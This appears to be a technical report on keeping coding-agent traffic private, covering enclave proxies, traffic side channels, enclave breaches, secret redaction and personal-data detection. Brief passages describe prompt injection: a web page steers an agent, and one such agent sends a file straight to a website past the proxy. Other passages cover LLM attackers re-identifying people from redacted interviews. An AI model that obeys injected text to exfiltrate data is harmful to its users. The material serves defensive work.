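Intel has published a more general mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a specific processor. Resetting the processor invalidates old statements. The tools for the mechanism had not shipped when the engineer wrote.

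All of these remedies require the client to trust the cloud company. That is often reasonable for an inspecting proxy, because the proxy's vendor has an obvious opportunity to read the traffic, while a cloud company that rents out the machine has little to gain from one customer's prompts and a large business to lose. It is less reasonable for a client worried about governments. In 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The engineer argues that authorities could compel a cloud company to tamper with the systems around an enclave, and that the customer would never find out.

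### What the host learns from sizes and timing

AEGIS lists message length and timing as permitted leaks and does not pad messages to disguise their size. Streamed answers reveal the most, because the sizes of the pieces and the delays between them form a pattern.

In the 2025 study *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers trained classifiers to recognise, from encrypted traffic alone, whether a conversation was about a chosen subject such as money laundering. They tested 28 language models. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the subject, the classifiers for many of the models could be tuned to raise no false alarms and still find 5 to 20 per cent of those on the subject. An observer could use such a classifier to pick out people for closer attention, but would have to choose the subject in advance, and the attack does not recover what anyone wrote.

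Inspection also leaks information to the proxy's host. When the filter blocks a request, the host can tell because nothing goes out to the provider. Redaction changes the length of a request. For example, replacing a 40-character key with a 14-character label makes the outgoing text 26 bytes shorter. A host that knows how much the proxy's other changes add or remove can infer that the request contained a secret, and may be able to guess what kind.

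Padding can hide this. If the proxy rounds every outgoing request up to a multiple of 1,024 bytes, both versions come to 48,128 bytes. This adds about 512 bytes per request on average, or roughly one per cent here. Two versions that fall on either side of a multiple would still differ in size. Rounding to larger multiples hides more of these differences but adds more bytes.

Hiding timing adds more overhead. The proxy can collect the model's text and release it at fixed intervals, sending dummy data when there is no text. With an interval of 200 milliseconds, a reader would notice that the answer is slightly jerky, while a coding agent that waits for a complete tool call would be delayed by at most 200 milliseconds. The Microsoft researchers tested random padding, grouping tokens together and inserting extra packets, each of which made their attack less accurate but didn't stop it completely.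 OpenAI responded by adding a field of random length to each piece of a streamed answer.

An attested proxy is a good place for these defences because it handles the plaintext and can detect where each piece begins and ends. One implementation can also serve every provider. Clients can confirm from the measured code that padding is on, and the host cannot switch it off. Even a faithful relay could pad, because TLS 1.3 lets a sender add filler that the receiver discards before reading the message.

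Only the provider can pad its answer on the way to the proxy, and the proxy's host carries that traffic. Padding by the proxy therefore protects much better against someone watching the customer's network than against the host. The token counts that AEGIS gives the host for billing would also undo much of the benefit of padding. A proxy could report rounded counts, or one total per day, if the customer accepted a less detailed bill.

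### Text that leaves the enclave on purpose

After the proxy forwards a request, the provider's policy determines what happens to it. Many business customers negotiate zero data retention agreements, in which the provider promises not to keep prompts or answers, but these commonly make exceptions for suspected misuse. For example, Anthropic's published policy in 2025 allowed it to keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its safety classifiers had flagged them.

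Exceptions like this matter for agents because an agent's requests contain text that its owner did not write. If an agent reads a web page that contains an attack, the provider's classifier might flag the entire request, including the source code the agent was working on. An injection filter at the proxy reduces this risk by stopping some of those requests before they reach the provider.

The proxy may also keep flagged requests, since a security team cannot tell a real attack from a false alarm without seeing the text. This archive would concentrate the most sensitive traffic. If the enclave writes it to an ordinary database, the operator can read text that the hardware kept it from reading in memory. To prevent this, the enclave could redact each flagged request and encrypt it with a key that only the customer holds. It could instead store only the rule name and score, but reviewers would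 then have little evidence for judging whether an attack was real. A buyer should ask what a vendor does with flagged requests, because "we do not log prompts" may describe only the requests that passed the filter.

### Running the model inside an enclave

Attested model serving runs the model itself in an enclave, so the prompt no longer has to reach the provider in readable form. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the client checks an attestation and encrypts its prompt to a protected machine with a GPU. A proxy inside that machine decrypts the prompt and passes it to the software that runs the model. An outsider can then check a promise not to keep data against published code.

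The main drawback is a limited choice of models. Somebody has to load the model into an enclave, so customers can use only models with downloadable weights or models whose developers offer enclave inference themselves. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell attested access to models. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published papers on it. Meta already uses private inference for WhatsApp, on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) notes that Meta's Incognito Chat, which is built on this system, handles only text. A company that wants a particular frontier model for its coding agent will often still have to send prompts that the provider can read.

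Attested serving also makes redaction less important, since the provider's staff should not be able to read the prompt, but it does not protect against injected instructions.

Several of these services had problems in November 2026, mostly from ordinary causes. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them. After the results came out, OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Miller reports that the breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave, and that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard. Miller argues that the enclave should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly.

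NEAR AI was using an enclave, but the software inside it failed. The company runs its models with SGLang, an open-source program with administrative functions for tasks such as updating a model. One of these functions can run code contained in incoming data, and NEAR AI had not set a password for them. NEAR AI's own proxy was supposed to keep outsiders away, but a bug let a request through, and an attacker ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November. The measurement would not have revealed this. Teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed the published code and flagged the missing password in August, but it missed both the proxy bug and the function that could run code.

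Venice had a design flaw. Its service encrypts the prompt, but the key for encrypting the answer travels outside the encrypted part, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. An insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews had missed this since March, including one by Miller. Miller writes that the software has had only one professional audit, which covered a component that these services share. So a forgotten password or a debug setting is probably a greater risk at present to customers of a proxy in an enclave than the memory-bus attacks, which got more attention.

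### The objection from private messaging

Some privacy advocates think enclaves are the wrong answer for the most sensitive conversations. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, published in September 2026 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) start from end-to-end encryption. Only the people in a conversation hold the keys, which gives a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company cannot read the messages. Portnoy and Klosowski worry less about AI features that run on the phone than about those that run on a company's server, which need the text there. They question whether an enclave solves that problem.

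*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a 2025 article for the American Civil Liberties Union, discusses WhatsApp and argues that enclaves rest on "shaky foundations", particularly against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It says that anyone who wants AI in a chat should run it on their own device. The memory-bus attacks support this argument. Breaking modern encryption would take a mathematical breakthrough, whereas a company that owns its servers could attack an enclave by attaching a $1,000 device to the server.

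Many useful services cannot run on a phone. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* points out that a cloud server needs unencrypted data to do most useful work, unless it uses computationally intensive techniques to compute on encrypted data. For anyone using a cloud model, the realistic alternative to an enclave is an ordinary server that its operator can read at will. An enclave makes spying more difficult and more likely to leave witnesses. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, has described its purpose as making forced disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive".

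Both sides can be right because they start from different baselines. A WhatsApp conversation is already private from Meta, so sending it to an enclave weakens its protection, and the EFF has good reason to object. A coding agent's traffic already reaches a model provider in readable form, often through a gateway that can also read it. Moving that gateway into an enclave removes one party that can read the traffic, provided the operator cannot get at the machine. The EFF's criticism would fully apply to a vendor that called such a proxy end-to-end encrypted.

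## Redacting secrets the proxy already knows

A proxy can most easily keep passwords from the provider when it already has a list of them, because it only needs to compare text. In 1claw's Shroud, the list comes from the customer's vault. Unlisted credentials require pattern detection, which is less certain.

### Finding many strings in one pass

Searching a request for each secret separately would take 5,000 passes for 5,000 secrets. *Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes an algorithm that finds them all in one pass. It cut the running time of a library's bibliographic search program to between a fifth and a tenth of what it had been. According to 1claw, Shroud uses the same algorithm.

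The algorithm first turns the list into an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. Every state after the start represents the beginning of at least one secret. If the secrets are `tap9` and `apex`, one chain of states spells t, ta, tap, tap9, and the other spells a, ap, ape, apex. Every state after the start also has a fallback, the state to try when no arrow fits the next character. Moving to the fallback drops characters from the front of the matched text until the rest is the beginning of a secret. For "tap" this leaves "ap", the beginning of `apex`.

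A scan of the text "tapex" then goes as follows.

| Next character | Step | Matched so far |
|---|---|---|
| t | Follow an arrow from the start | t |
| a | Follow an arrow | ta |
| p | Follow an arrow | tap |
| e | No arrow fits, so fall back to "ap", then follow an arrow | ape |
| x | Follow an arrow and report a match | apex |

The scan never rereads earlier text. Each fallback shortens the matched text, and each character read lengthens it by at most one character, so there cannot be more fallbacks than characters. Aho and Corasick use this to prove that a text of n characters takes fewer than 2n moves, however many secrets are on the list. Here, five characters took six moves.

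Building the automaton takes time proportional to the combined length of the secrets. *Struct aho_corasick::AhoCorasick*, the docs.rs manual for a Rust library that implements the algorithm, reports a build time of 275 milliseconds and memory use of 21 megabytes for 100,000 Wikipedia titles. A proxy can easily rebuild its automaton every minute.

When Shroud finds a match, it substitutes a label containing the secret's path in the vault. In 1claw's example, the password `s3cret-pr0d-db-pw-2026!` becomes `[REDACTED:databases/prod/password]`. Shroud scans the model's replies in the same way. This second scan can keep a secret out of the agent's files, but it cannot hide the secret from the provider, whose model has already produced it.

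### What exact matching guarantees

If the list is complete and current, and the proxy has decoded the text as the filter expects, the proxy forwards no listed secret verbatim. In symbols, if K is the list and R(x) is the redacted form of a request x, then:

for every k in K, k is not a substring of R(x)

Redacting a list of known secrets provides a stronger guarantee than a classifier can, and an auditor can test it by searching the proxy's output for every string on the list.

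The promise covers only whole secrets. If `winter` and `winter2026!` are both on the list, the Rust library by default reports a match as soon as it is complete, so it would find `winter` and let `2026!` through to the provider, which is 5 of the longer password's 11 characters. The library can instead prefer the longer match, according to docs.rs' *Crate aho_corasick*, and a redactor for agents on pkg.go.dev sorts its secrets longest first. If one secret starts in the middle of another, even the longest-match rule can leave the end of the second secret in the text, so the program has to merge the overlapping matches and replace the whole stretch.

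Overlapping matches are easy to redact incorrectly. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, published a demonstration gateway that turned a connection address into "REDACTEDCTEDACTED", probably because it replaced several overlapping matches one after another. No part of the secret survived in that case. 1claw's documentation does not describe how Shroud handles overlaps.

### When the list is incomplete or out of date

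Build servers, which test and deploy software automatically, have for years masked a list of known secrets in their logs, but the list is often incomplete. One GitLab customer had repeated leaks because its jobs exchanged stored credentials for temporary tokens, which were not on the list. The same happens with any secret that a job derives from another, according to the code-scanning tool CodeQL. An agent can easily cause this kind of leak if it logs in to a cloud service with a command that prints a session token, because its next request to the model will contain the token.

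The list may also be shorter than the customer assumes. GitHub's *Secrets* notes that its build runner can redact only the secrets used in the current job. 1claw describes Shroud's list in one place as every secret in the vault and in another as only those the agent can access. Under the second description, if an agent opened a file containing another team's password, which that team had left readable, Shroud would not redact the password before it went to the provider.

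Even a complete list is sometimes out of date. Shroud refreshes its list every 60 seconds, so a key created five seconds after a refresh is unprotected for the next 55 seconds. This gap matters because an agent that creates a key gets it back in the command's output and sends that output to the model within seconds. The next refresh protects later requests, but by then the provider already has the key.

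Shortening the interval would narrow this gap but not close it. The vault could instead withhold each new secret until every proxy confirms that it has loaded it. Some secrets don't come from the vault. Buildkite, another build service, lets a running job add such a value to the redactor, but this covers only later output. A replaced password should stay on the list until it no longer works, because an agent resends much of its conversation with every request and the old password can keep appearing in the text.

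### Escaped text and very short secrets

A listed secret gets past the proxy if it appears in the request in a different form. Agents send requests as JSON, a text format that puts a backslash before each quotation mark or backslash in a string and writes a line break as `\n`. A password containing a quotation mark therefore changes each time a program wraps it in JSON.

| Where the password appears | What the text contains |
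|---|---|
| In the vault | `ab"cd` |
| In a prompt, once the agent has encoded it as JSON | `ab\"cd` |
| In a JSON file that the agent read and put in its request | `ab\\\"cd` |

A filter that scans the raw request would miss both of the lower forms. If it decoded the request first, it would catch the secret in the prompt but still miss the one in the file, whose contents have their own layer of JSON encoding. Private keys are even harder to catch because they span many lines. Some agents' file-reading tools number each line, so the key no longer appears as one continuous string even after correct decoding.

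GitLab avoids much of this by refusing to mask a value that contains spaces, line breaks or most punctuation. GitHub advises against storing a whole block of JSON as one secret. If a program prints only the password from inside the block, that text does not match the stored value.

The order of the filters also matters. 1claw's diagram puts redaction second and Unicode normalisation, which replaces look-alike characters with standard ones, eighth. If the proxy sends the normalised text to the provider, normalisation could turn a variant that redaction missed into a listed secret. A proxy can prevent this by redacting last or by scanning again just before it forwards the request.

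The scan also has to cover every part of the request. LiteLLM's *Secret Detection/Redaction (Enterprise-only)* describes a setting that sends tool results to the model unmasked, including any password in a file the agent has opened.

Very short secrets cause the opposite problem, since they also match text that is not secret. If a customer's PIN is 2026, the filter will alter every date in 2026. If a test account's password is `admin`, the filter will alter every function and folder name that contains the word, and the agent will get broken code. A redaction library on pkg.go.dev ignores values under six characters so that a setting of "none" does not remove that word from useful output. GitLab requires values to have at least eight characters.

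A minimum length leaves any shorter secrets unprotected, so the customer should replace them with longer ones where possible. 1claw documents a default minimum of eight characters for partial matches but none for whole secrets. Shroud's labels could also expose a short secret. If a customer's password were `prod`, the label `[REDACTED:databases/prod/password]` would send it to the provider.

### Secrets that arrive in pieces

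The proxy can wait for a whole request before scanning it, but a streamed reply arrives in small pieces. If one piece ends in "ta" and the next begins with "pex", a filter that scans each separately will not find `apex`. The proxy must therefore hold back any text that might be the start of a secret. If the longest secret has L characters, the proxy never needs to hold more than L − 1, because L characters would contain the whole secret.

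The automaton's state records the longest ending of the text that could still become a secret, and the proxy holds that ending back. Suppose the first piece is "the ta". The proxy sends "the " and holds "ta". If the next piece is "ble", no secret is still possible, and the proxy releases everything. If it is "pex", the proxy releases the "t" and replaces `apex` with a label. Under a longest-match rule, the proxy would also have to hold a complete match that might grow into a longer one.

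Following the automaton delays text much less than always holding L − 1 characters. If the list included a 3,200-character private key and the model wrote 200 characters a second, a fixed delay would make every reply 16 seconds late. Most ordinary text matches the start of a secret for only a few characters at most, so the automaton would rarely cause a noticeable pause.

Without this, an early version of GitLab's log masking sometimes revealed a secret in full, depending on how the program split a line as it wrote the log, according to GitLab's *Continuous masking of masked variables above 4KiB*. A later version could still reveal the tail of a secret longer than 4 kilobytes. The proposed fix was to count how much of a secret had matched so far and write nothing until the match succeeded or failed.

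Model replies add a complication because providers typically wrap each piece of a reply in its own JSON message, so a secret that spans two pieces is interrupted by JSON. The proxy has to extract the text from each message and join it before scanning. 1claw's documentation does not explain how Shroud handles secrets split this way.

### Removing a string and removing information

Even if every condition holds, the provider can still learn a secret, because exact matching only removes specific strings and the same information can take other forms. An agent might send the secret in another encoding, split it between two messages, describe it ("the street our office is on, then the year we moved") or reveal only part of it. For this reason, GitHub says of its log masking that "this redaction is not guaranteed".

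Partial disclosure can be nearly as bad as full disclosure. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62¹², or about 3 × 10²¹, possible values. If a message reveals the first eight characters, only 62⁴, or about 14.8 million, remain. A program that tried 1,000 a second would try them all in about four hours. A proxy that guarantees only that the whole password never appears would still allow this leak.

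Many of these changes happen by accident. For example, basic authentication on websites joins the user name and password with a colon and encodes them in Base64, a common way of writing data in plain letters and digits. The password `tapex` alone becomes `dGFwZXg=`, but with the user name `u` in front, the result is `dTp0YXBleA==`. Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so a password's encoding depends on where it starts. Adding one Base64 copy of each secret to the list would therefore miss many cases, and it works better to decode the text and search the result.

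Decoders work well against accidental leaks because programs use only a few common encodings, but they cannot stop someone who chooses an encoding to get past them. A sender and receiver can agree on any reversible scheme, and swapping letters and digits according to a private table already allows 62!, or about 3 × 10⁸⁵, schemes. Any message could stand for the password under some scheme, so a filter that covered every encoding would have to block every message.

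An attacker who controls an agent through injected text may not need to hide the secret from the filter. If the agent runs a command that sends a file directly from the developer's machine to a website, the file's contents never pass through the proxy. The surest protection is for the agent never to hold the credential.

### What wider matching adds and costs

Shroud offers three checks beyond exact matching. It can decode Base64 and search the result, look for secrets split between messages, and flag text that reveals the beginning of a secret. 1claw's default preset lists only the first, and its strict preset lists all three. The documentation gives no error rates for these checks.

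Decoding is probably worthwhile for most customers, since Base64 often appears in configuration files. But the amount of text to scan grows quickly if the filter tries many encodings or several layers of them. Five decoders applied in every order up to three layers deep could produce up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 extra versions of the text. When the filter finds a secret inside encoded text, it also has to correctly re-encode the redacted text or discard the whole block, which might be a file the agent needs.

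Partial matching produces more false alarms because many services start all their keys with the same public prefix. 1claw's examples use keys that begin with `sk-live-`, which is eight characters long, the default minimum for a partial match. If the prefix counted, the filter would flag any documentation that showed the key format. A filter can ignore prefixes, but someone then has to maintain a list of them for every service.

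Looking for split secrets is harder because the filter needs rules for which fragments belong together and how much unrelated text may separate them. The looser those rules are, the more often the filter will assemble a "secret" from harmless pieces. For a coding agent, decoding the common formats and only warning about partial matches seems sensible, because a false replacement can damage code.

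### How a visible redaction can confirm a guess

Redaction can itself reveal information. If someone puts a guess into the text and the filter replaces it with a label, the guess was right. Shroud's label also includes the secret's location in the vault, which helps the model understand what is missing but also shows an observer which account the guess would open.

The provider could test guesses this way. Agents send earlier replies back as part of the conversation, so a dishonest provider could include a list of guesses in a reply and see which one came back as a label. An employee who is allowed to use the agent but not to read the production password could also paste in guesses and ask the model to repeat them. If Shroud's list covers the whole vault, the employee could test guesses about every team's secrets. If it covers only what the agent can access, there is less to test, but other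 teams' passwords can pass through unredacted.

This matters most for secrets with few possible values. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000, and all of them fit in one request of about 50,000 characters, a hundredth of the maximum size Shroud accepts. Nobody could list every possible value of a random 40-character key, but partial matching makes even a long key easier to guess. If a filter visibly reacts to a correct beginning, someone can work out the rest in small steps, which takes far fewer tries than guessing the whole key at once.

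A plainer label would hide which account the secret belongs to but would still confirm the guess. Blocking the request or replacing the secret with a realistic fake would also confirm it, because the observer knows what the original text said. The proxy can limit how many matches it allows per hour and alert the customer when one request triggers several, but neither measure helps if the first guess is right. It is safer to list only long, random secrets and to replace any PIN or short password that protects something important.

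## Redacting unknown credentials and personal data

A list of known secrets does not help with a key that a colleague pasted into a chat, or with a customer's name in a support ticket. To catch these, a proxy has to determine from the text itself whether a string is sensitive, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### Patterns, randomness, names and context

The simplest detectors match known formats. 1claw's Shroud looks for email addresses, card numbers, US phone and Social Security numbers, IPv4 addresses, and Amazon access keys ("AKIA" followed by 16 characters). It also looks for words such as "key" or "password" followed by a value of at least 20 characters. Distinctive formats are easy to catch. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), fixed rules scored between 95.5 and 100 per cent on emails, access tokens, bank cards and several Russian official numbers. Some formats, such as card numbers, also include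 a check digit. Only one random 16-digit number in ten passes the card-number check, so applying it removes most false alarms.

Pattern-based redaction misses credentials and personal data that its patterns don't describe. 1claw's own sample support ticket contains a customer's name, Social Security number, card number, email address and phone number, and the documented patterns cover all of these except the name, John Smith. They would also miss `password=winter2026!`, because the 11-character value is too short to match.

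Randomness tests look for keys that have no known format. They usually measure Shannon entropy, which is high when a string uses many different characters about equally often:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string made up of character c. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials left in the code of live websites, uses a threshold of 3.5 bits per character. The word `password` scores 2.75, and a long random key usually scores above 4. A string of n characters cannot score more than log₂ n, and log₂ 11 is 3.46, so the test never flags a password of 11 characters or fewer, however random it is.

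Many harmless strings also look random. For example, a coding agent's traffic contains many 40-digit hexadecimal numbers that identify saved versions of code, and these typically score about 3.7. The study's method therefore flags a random-looking string only if it has a label such as `apiKey` or `clientSecret`.

Named-entity recognition (NER) uses a model trained on labelled text to mark people, places and organisations, so it can catch a name such as "John Smith". Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines NER with pattern matching. Small language models use more context, which helps them distinguish Jordan the person from Jordan the country. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which has 1.5 billion parameters, labels eight categories of text, including names, account numbers and secrets. GLiNER, another family of small models, lets users describe categories in ordinary words.

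These models give each item a confidence score, and someone must choose a cut-off. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), a masking system for agents, leaves items below the cut-off unprotected unless they belong to a high-risk category.

### How Portcullis masks and restores a prompt

Portcullis, a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, combines several of these detectors in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. *Portcullis* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who provides a name, an email address and a home town, and asks for a short self-introduction.

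1. When Portcullis starts, the hardware produces an attestation that covers its software and a policy listing what it may do, such as receive a raw prompt or send a masked one.
2. The prompt arrives, and Portcullis searches it with patterns, Presidio and two other NER models, one of them trained in-house. A cache of entities it has already seen saves it from running the slower models again.
3. Portcullis replaces "Alice" with `<Name_1>`, the address with `<Email_1>` and the town with `<Location_1>`. It stores each pair in a table in the enclave's encrypted memory.
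4. The provider receives the masked prompt and returns an introduction for `<Name_1>`, who lives in `<Location_1>`.
5. Portcullis looks up the placeholders in its table, puts the original values back, and sends the user a normal answer.

Each person gets a different number, so the text the model receives still shows that `<Name_1>` wrote to `<Name_2>`. The table is a valuable target because it holds the sensitive values from many prompts.

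Zhan and colleagues tested detection on a labelled set of synthetic personal data and on emails from the energy company Enron. They compared Portcullis with Hide-and-Seek, an earlier system that uses small local models to hide and restore private details.

| Detector, used alone | Missed in the synthetic data | Missed in the Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Portcullis: patterns | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| Portcullis: in-house NER | 63.5% | 0.9% |
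| Portcullis: Presidio | 26.6% | 4.3% |
| Portcullis: BERT-NER | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 21.8% | 44.6% |

If Portcullis masks whatever any detector flags, the combination should miss no more than the best single detector, which missed 11 per cent of the synthetic data. False alarms were rare, though for BERT-NER the paper gives a rate of 0.2 per cent in its results table and 2 per cent in its text.

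The in-house model's 0.9 per cent on the Enron test overstates how well it finds unknown private details, because the test represents a company whose database already holds those details. That makes the task close to matching a known list. The same model missed nearly two thirds of the synthetic data.

Portcullis's best-known result is that it masks and restores data 96 times faster than Hide-and-Seek, taking 36.6 milliseconds per request instead of 3,533. But the language model took another 2,744 milliseconds in both cases, so the user waited 2.8 seconds instead of 6.3, a 2.3-fold speedup. Running inside the enclave accounted for only about 2.6 milliseconds.

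Zhan and colleagues also report "accuracy", meaning how closely the answer to the masked prompt matches the answer to the original. They turned each answer into a list of weighted word counts and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for answers with no words in common. With GPT-4o mini, both systems scored about 0.75 on the synthetic data, and Portcullis led by more than 0.1 on the Enron emails. Portcullis did less well on those emails with the smaller model Mistral-7B.

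Only the miss rate measures how much private text reaches the provider. The similarity score and the false-alarm rate measure usefulness, and the 96-fold figure measures speed. A proxy that masked nothing would have a similarity score close to 1, so poor privacy can raise that score.

### What current detectors find and miss

A detector's recall is the share of sensitive items it finds, so low recall leaves sensitive data exposed. Its precision is the share of the items it flags that are actually sensitive, so a detector with low precision also redacts harmless text.

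*Secrets That Survive Everything* compared nine scanners on 194 real credentials from 113 web applications in a single company's security review. The best scanner, SecretSifter, found 78 per cent. The study's first author, Gorijala, wrote SecretSifter, but the researchers built the reference list of credentials without it, using Claude Opus 4.7 and a manual search. Twenty-seven of the credentials were missed by all nine scanners.

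The researchers gave four of the other scanners six extra patterns for the most common credential types. On a subset of 129 credentials, this raised the recall of TruffleHog, a popular scanner, from 7 to 50 per cent. A company that uses an unusual key format should therefore add its own pattern rather than rely on a product's default settings. Extra patterns can also cause more false alarms. With the same additions, SecretFinder found 63 credentials but raised 1,402 false alarms, and a redacting proxy would replace each of those harmless strings with a label.

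For personal data, Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's detector on 32 datasets.

| Detector | Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | Credentials in website code | 86% | 78% |
| TruffleHog, with added patterns | The same | 90% | 37% |
| SecretFinder, with added patterns | The same | 4% | 32% |
| Privacy Filter | General synthetic personal data | 86% | 85% |
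| Privacy Filter | Synthetic medical text | 32% | 82% |
| Privacy Filter | Synthetic financial text in English | 64% | 49% |

The medical precision figure is probably an underestimate. *GLiNER Guard* notes that this dataset labels only data about the author of each text, so correctly detecting someone else's name counts as a false positive. The recall figures are more worrying. Privacy Filter was best at detecting emails and phone numbers and worst at detecting people's names. Its score for names, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 in English reference text, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian.

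*GLiNER2-PII* (2026) introduces a newer model but reports recall of 72 per cent on legal text and 68 per cent on medical text, so it does not clearly solve the problem. Large models do better on difficult cases. In *REDACT* (2026), GPT-4.1 found 74 per cent of the most sensitive items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77 per cent, while Presidio found 7 per cent. Presidio found only 2 per cent of items that the text mentioned in part. But the large models normally run on a provider's servers, so a proxy that used one to find secrets in a prompt would send those secrets to the provider.

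Scores also depend heavily on the test. Presidio missed 27 per cent of the synthetic data in the Portcullis study, but 87 per cent in *PIIBench* (2026), which counts a detection only if its category and exact boundaries are right. Detectors tend to do better on data from their own developers. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) found that GLiNER Guard caught 87 per cent of official numbers in its developers' dataset and 71 per cent in another.

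Very high scores for language models that classify secrets should be read with similar care. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses patterns to find possible secrets and a model with 8 billion parameters to decide which are real. The model scored 0.985 on 3,000 candidates, half of them real. If it misclassified 1.5 per cent of both the real and the false candidates, then in traffic where only one candidate in 100 is real, it would raise about 148 false alarms for every 98 secrets it caught, a precision of 40 per cent. The model also cannot find a secret that the patterns missed.

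A buyer should ask for a detector's recall at a fixed false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, because otherwise a vendor can raise recall just by flagging more text. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors this way, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on real chatbot conversations.

### How small miss rates add up

A detector with 99 per cent recall sounds nearly perfect, but a long agent session can contain many sensitive items. If a detector has recall r and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all n items is

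P(all caught) = rⁿ

If misses are independent, a filter with 99 per cent recall has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of catching all 100 items, so at least one gets through about 63 per cent of the time.

| Recall | Chance of catching all 10 items | Chance of catching all 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 14% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

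Beskorovainyi measured the effect on 1,000 synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries in each of two languages. The best existing tools left at least one whole value visible in 58 per cent of the British documents and 61 per cent of the Russian ones. A British document held about 26 relevant values. If errors were independent, a tool that caught 96.7 per cent of values would still miss at least one in 58 per cent of such documents.

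Real errors are not independent, because a detector that does not recognise a key format will miss every key in that format, and will miss the same key again each time the agent resends the conversation. For a given recall, this clustering makes a document with no leaks more likely than the formula predicts, but a document that does leak will probably leak more.

Beskorovainyi's own tool left a whole value visible in 0.2 per cent of the British documents and 0.3 per cent of the Russian ones. This shows that much better results are possible when a detector closely fits its material. But he developed the tool on earlier documents from the same generator and did not test it on real ones.

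### Why perfect detection would not make text anonymous

Details that are not identifiers on their own can identify a person when combined. If a filter removes every name, address and number from a letter but leaves a description of the only heart surgeon in a small town who also races sailing boats, many readers could still find that person. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87 per cent of Americans.

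Krčo and colleagues tested how well anonymisation tools prevent re-identification. They took 100 profiles from US census data, each with five details that were highly identifying in combination. They added a direct identifier, such as a name or phone number, and had GPT-4.1 write each profile into a medical conversation, a chatbot exchange or a meeting transcript. After a tool had anonymised the text, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, or if the details it recovered fitted fewer than about five people in the country.

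| Anonymisation | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual forms | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt by Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |

Azure did best partly because it removed a lot of harmless text. When the text only implied the details, Presidio barely helped, since there was little for it to match. In another test, using texts with nine indirect details and no direct identifiers, the attacker still re-identified 60 per cent of people after Presidio had processed the text.

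An attacker with web access can identify people from details that masking leaves in place. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews about work from public information on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Language models then tried to name each person, in most cases with up to ten web searches. The redaction test used 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 attackers had succeeded. Masking with Presidio reduced the attackers' average success rate from 75 to 62 per cent, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85 per cent of the interviews. Presidio had changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, because most of the clues were ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a period of time.

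Cutting off web access would not stop every attack. Three models with downloadable weights identified the right person in 15 to 28 per cent of all the interviews without searching, using what they had learned in training. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones reduced average success in the redaction test to 34 per cent, but some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

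Both studies chose people who were easy to identify, and Wen and Li's subjects had put their details online, so these figures are not estimates for the average person. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published. They found matches for 43 people, or 3.4 per cent, but could not confirm them. That figure is more realistic for ordinary text, but still serious for a company that has promised anonymity.

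The masked strings themselves are harder to recover. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), a model asked to guess the values behind placeholders got 1.53 per cent right. Redaction can therefore keep a phone number from the provider while leaving its owner identifiable. The same problem affects company secrets, since replacing a product's code name does not hide a description of what the product does.

### What masking does to the answers

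Masking removes information that the model might need. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, with and without masking. They put the original values back into the answers before scoring, so the comparison measures any loss that remains after restoration.

Masking usually lowered scores by less than five percentage points on tests of school science, common sense and following instructions. On RGB, which asks models to answer from supplied documents, scores fell by 22 to 47 points. Its questions depend on the names and places that the masking removed. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed the same or improved, perhaps because the models saw fewer names that they associated with false claims. Telling the model about the masking did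 not help. Numbered placeholders worked better than a single "redacted" label, which makes everyone in a document look like the same person.

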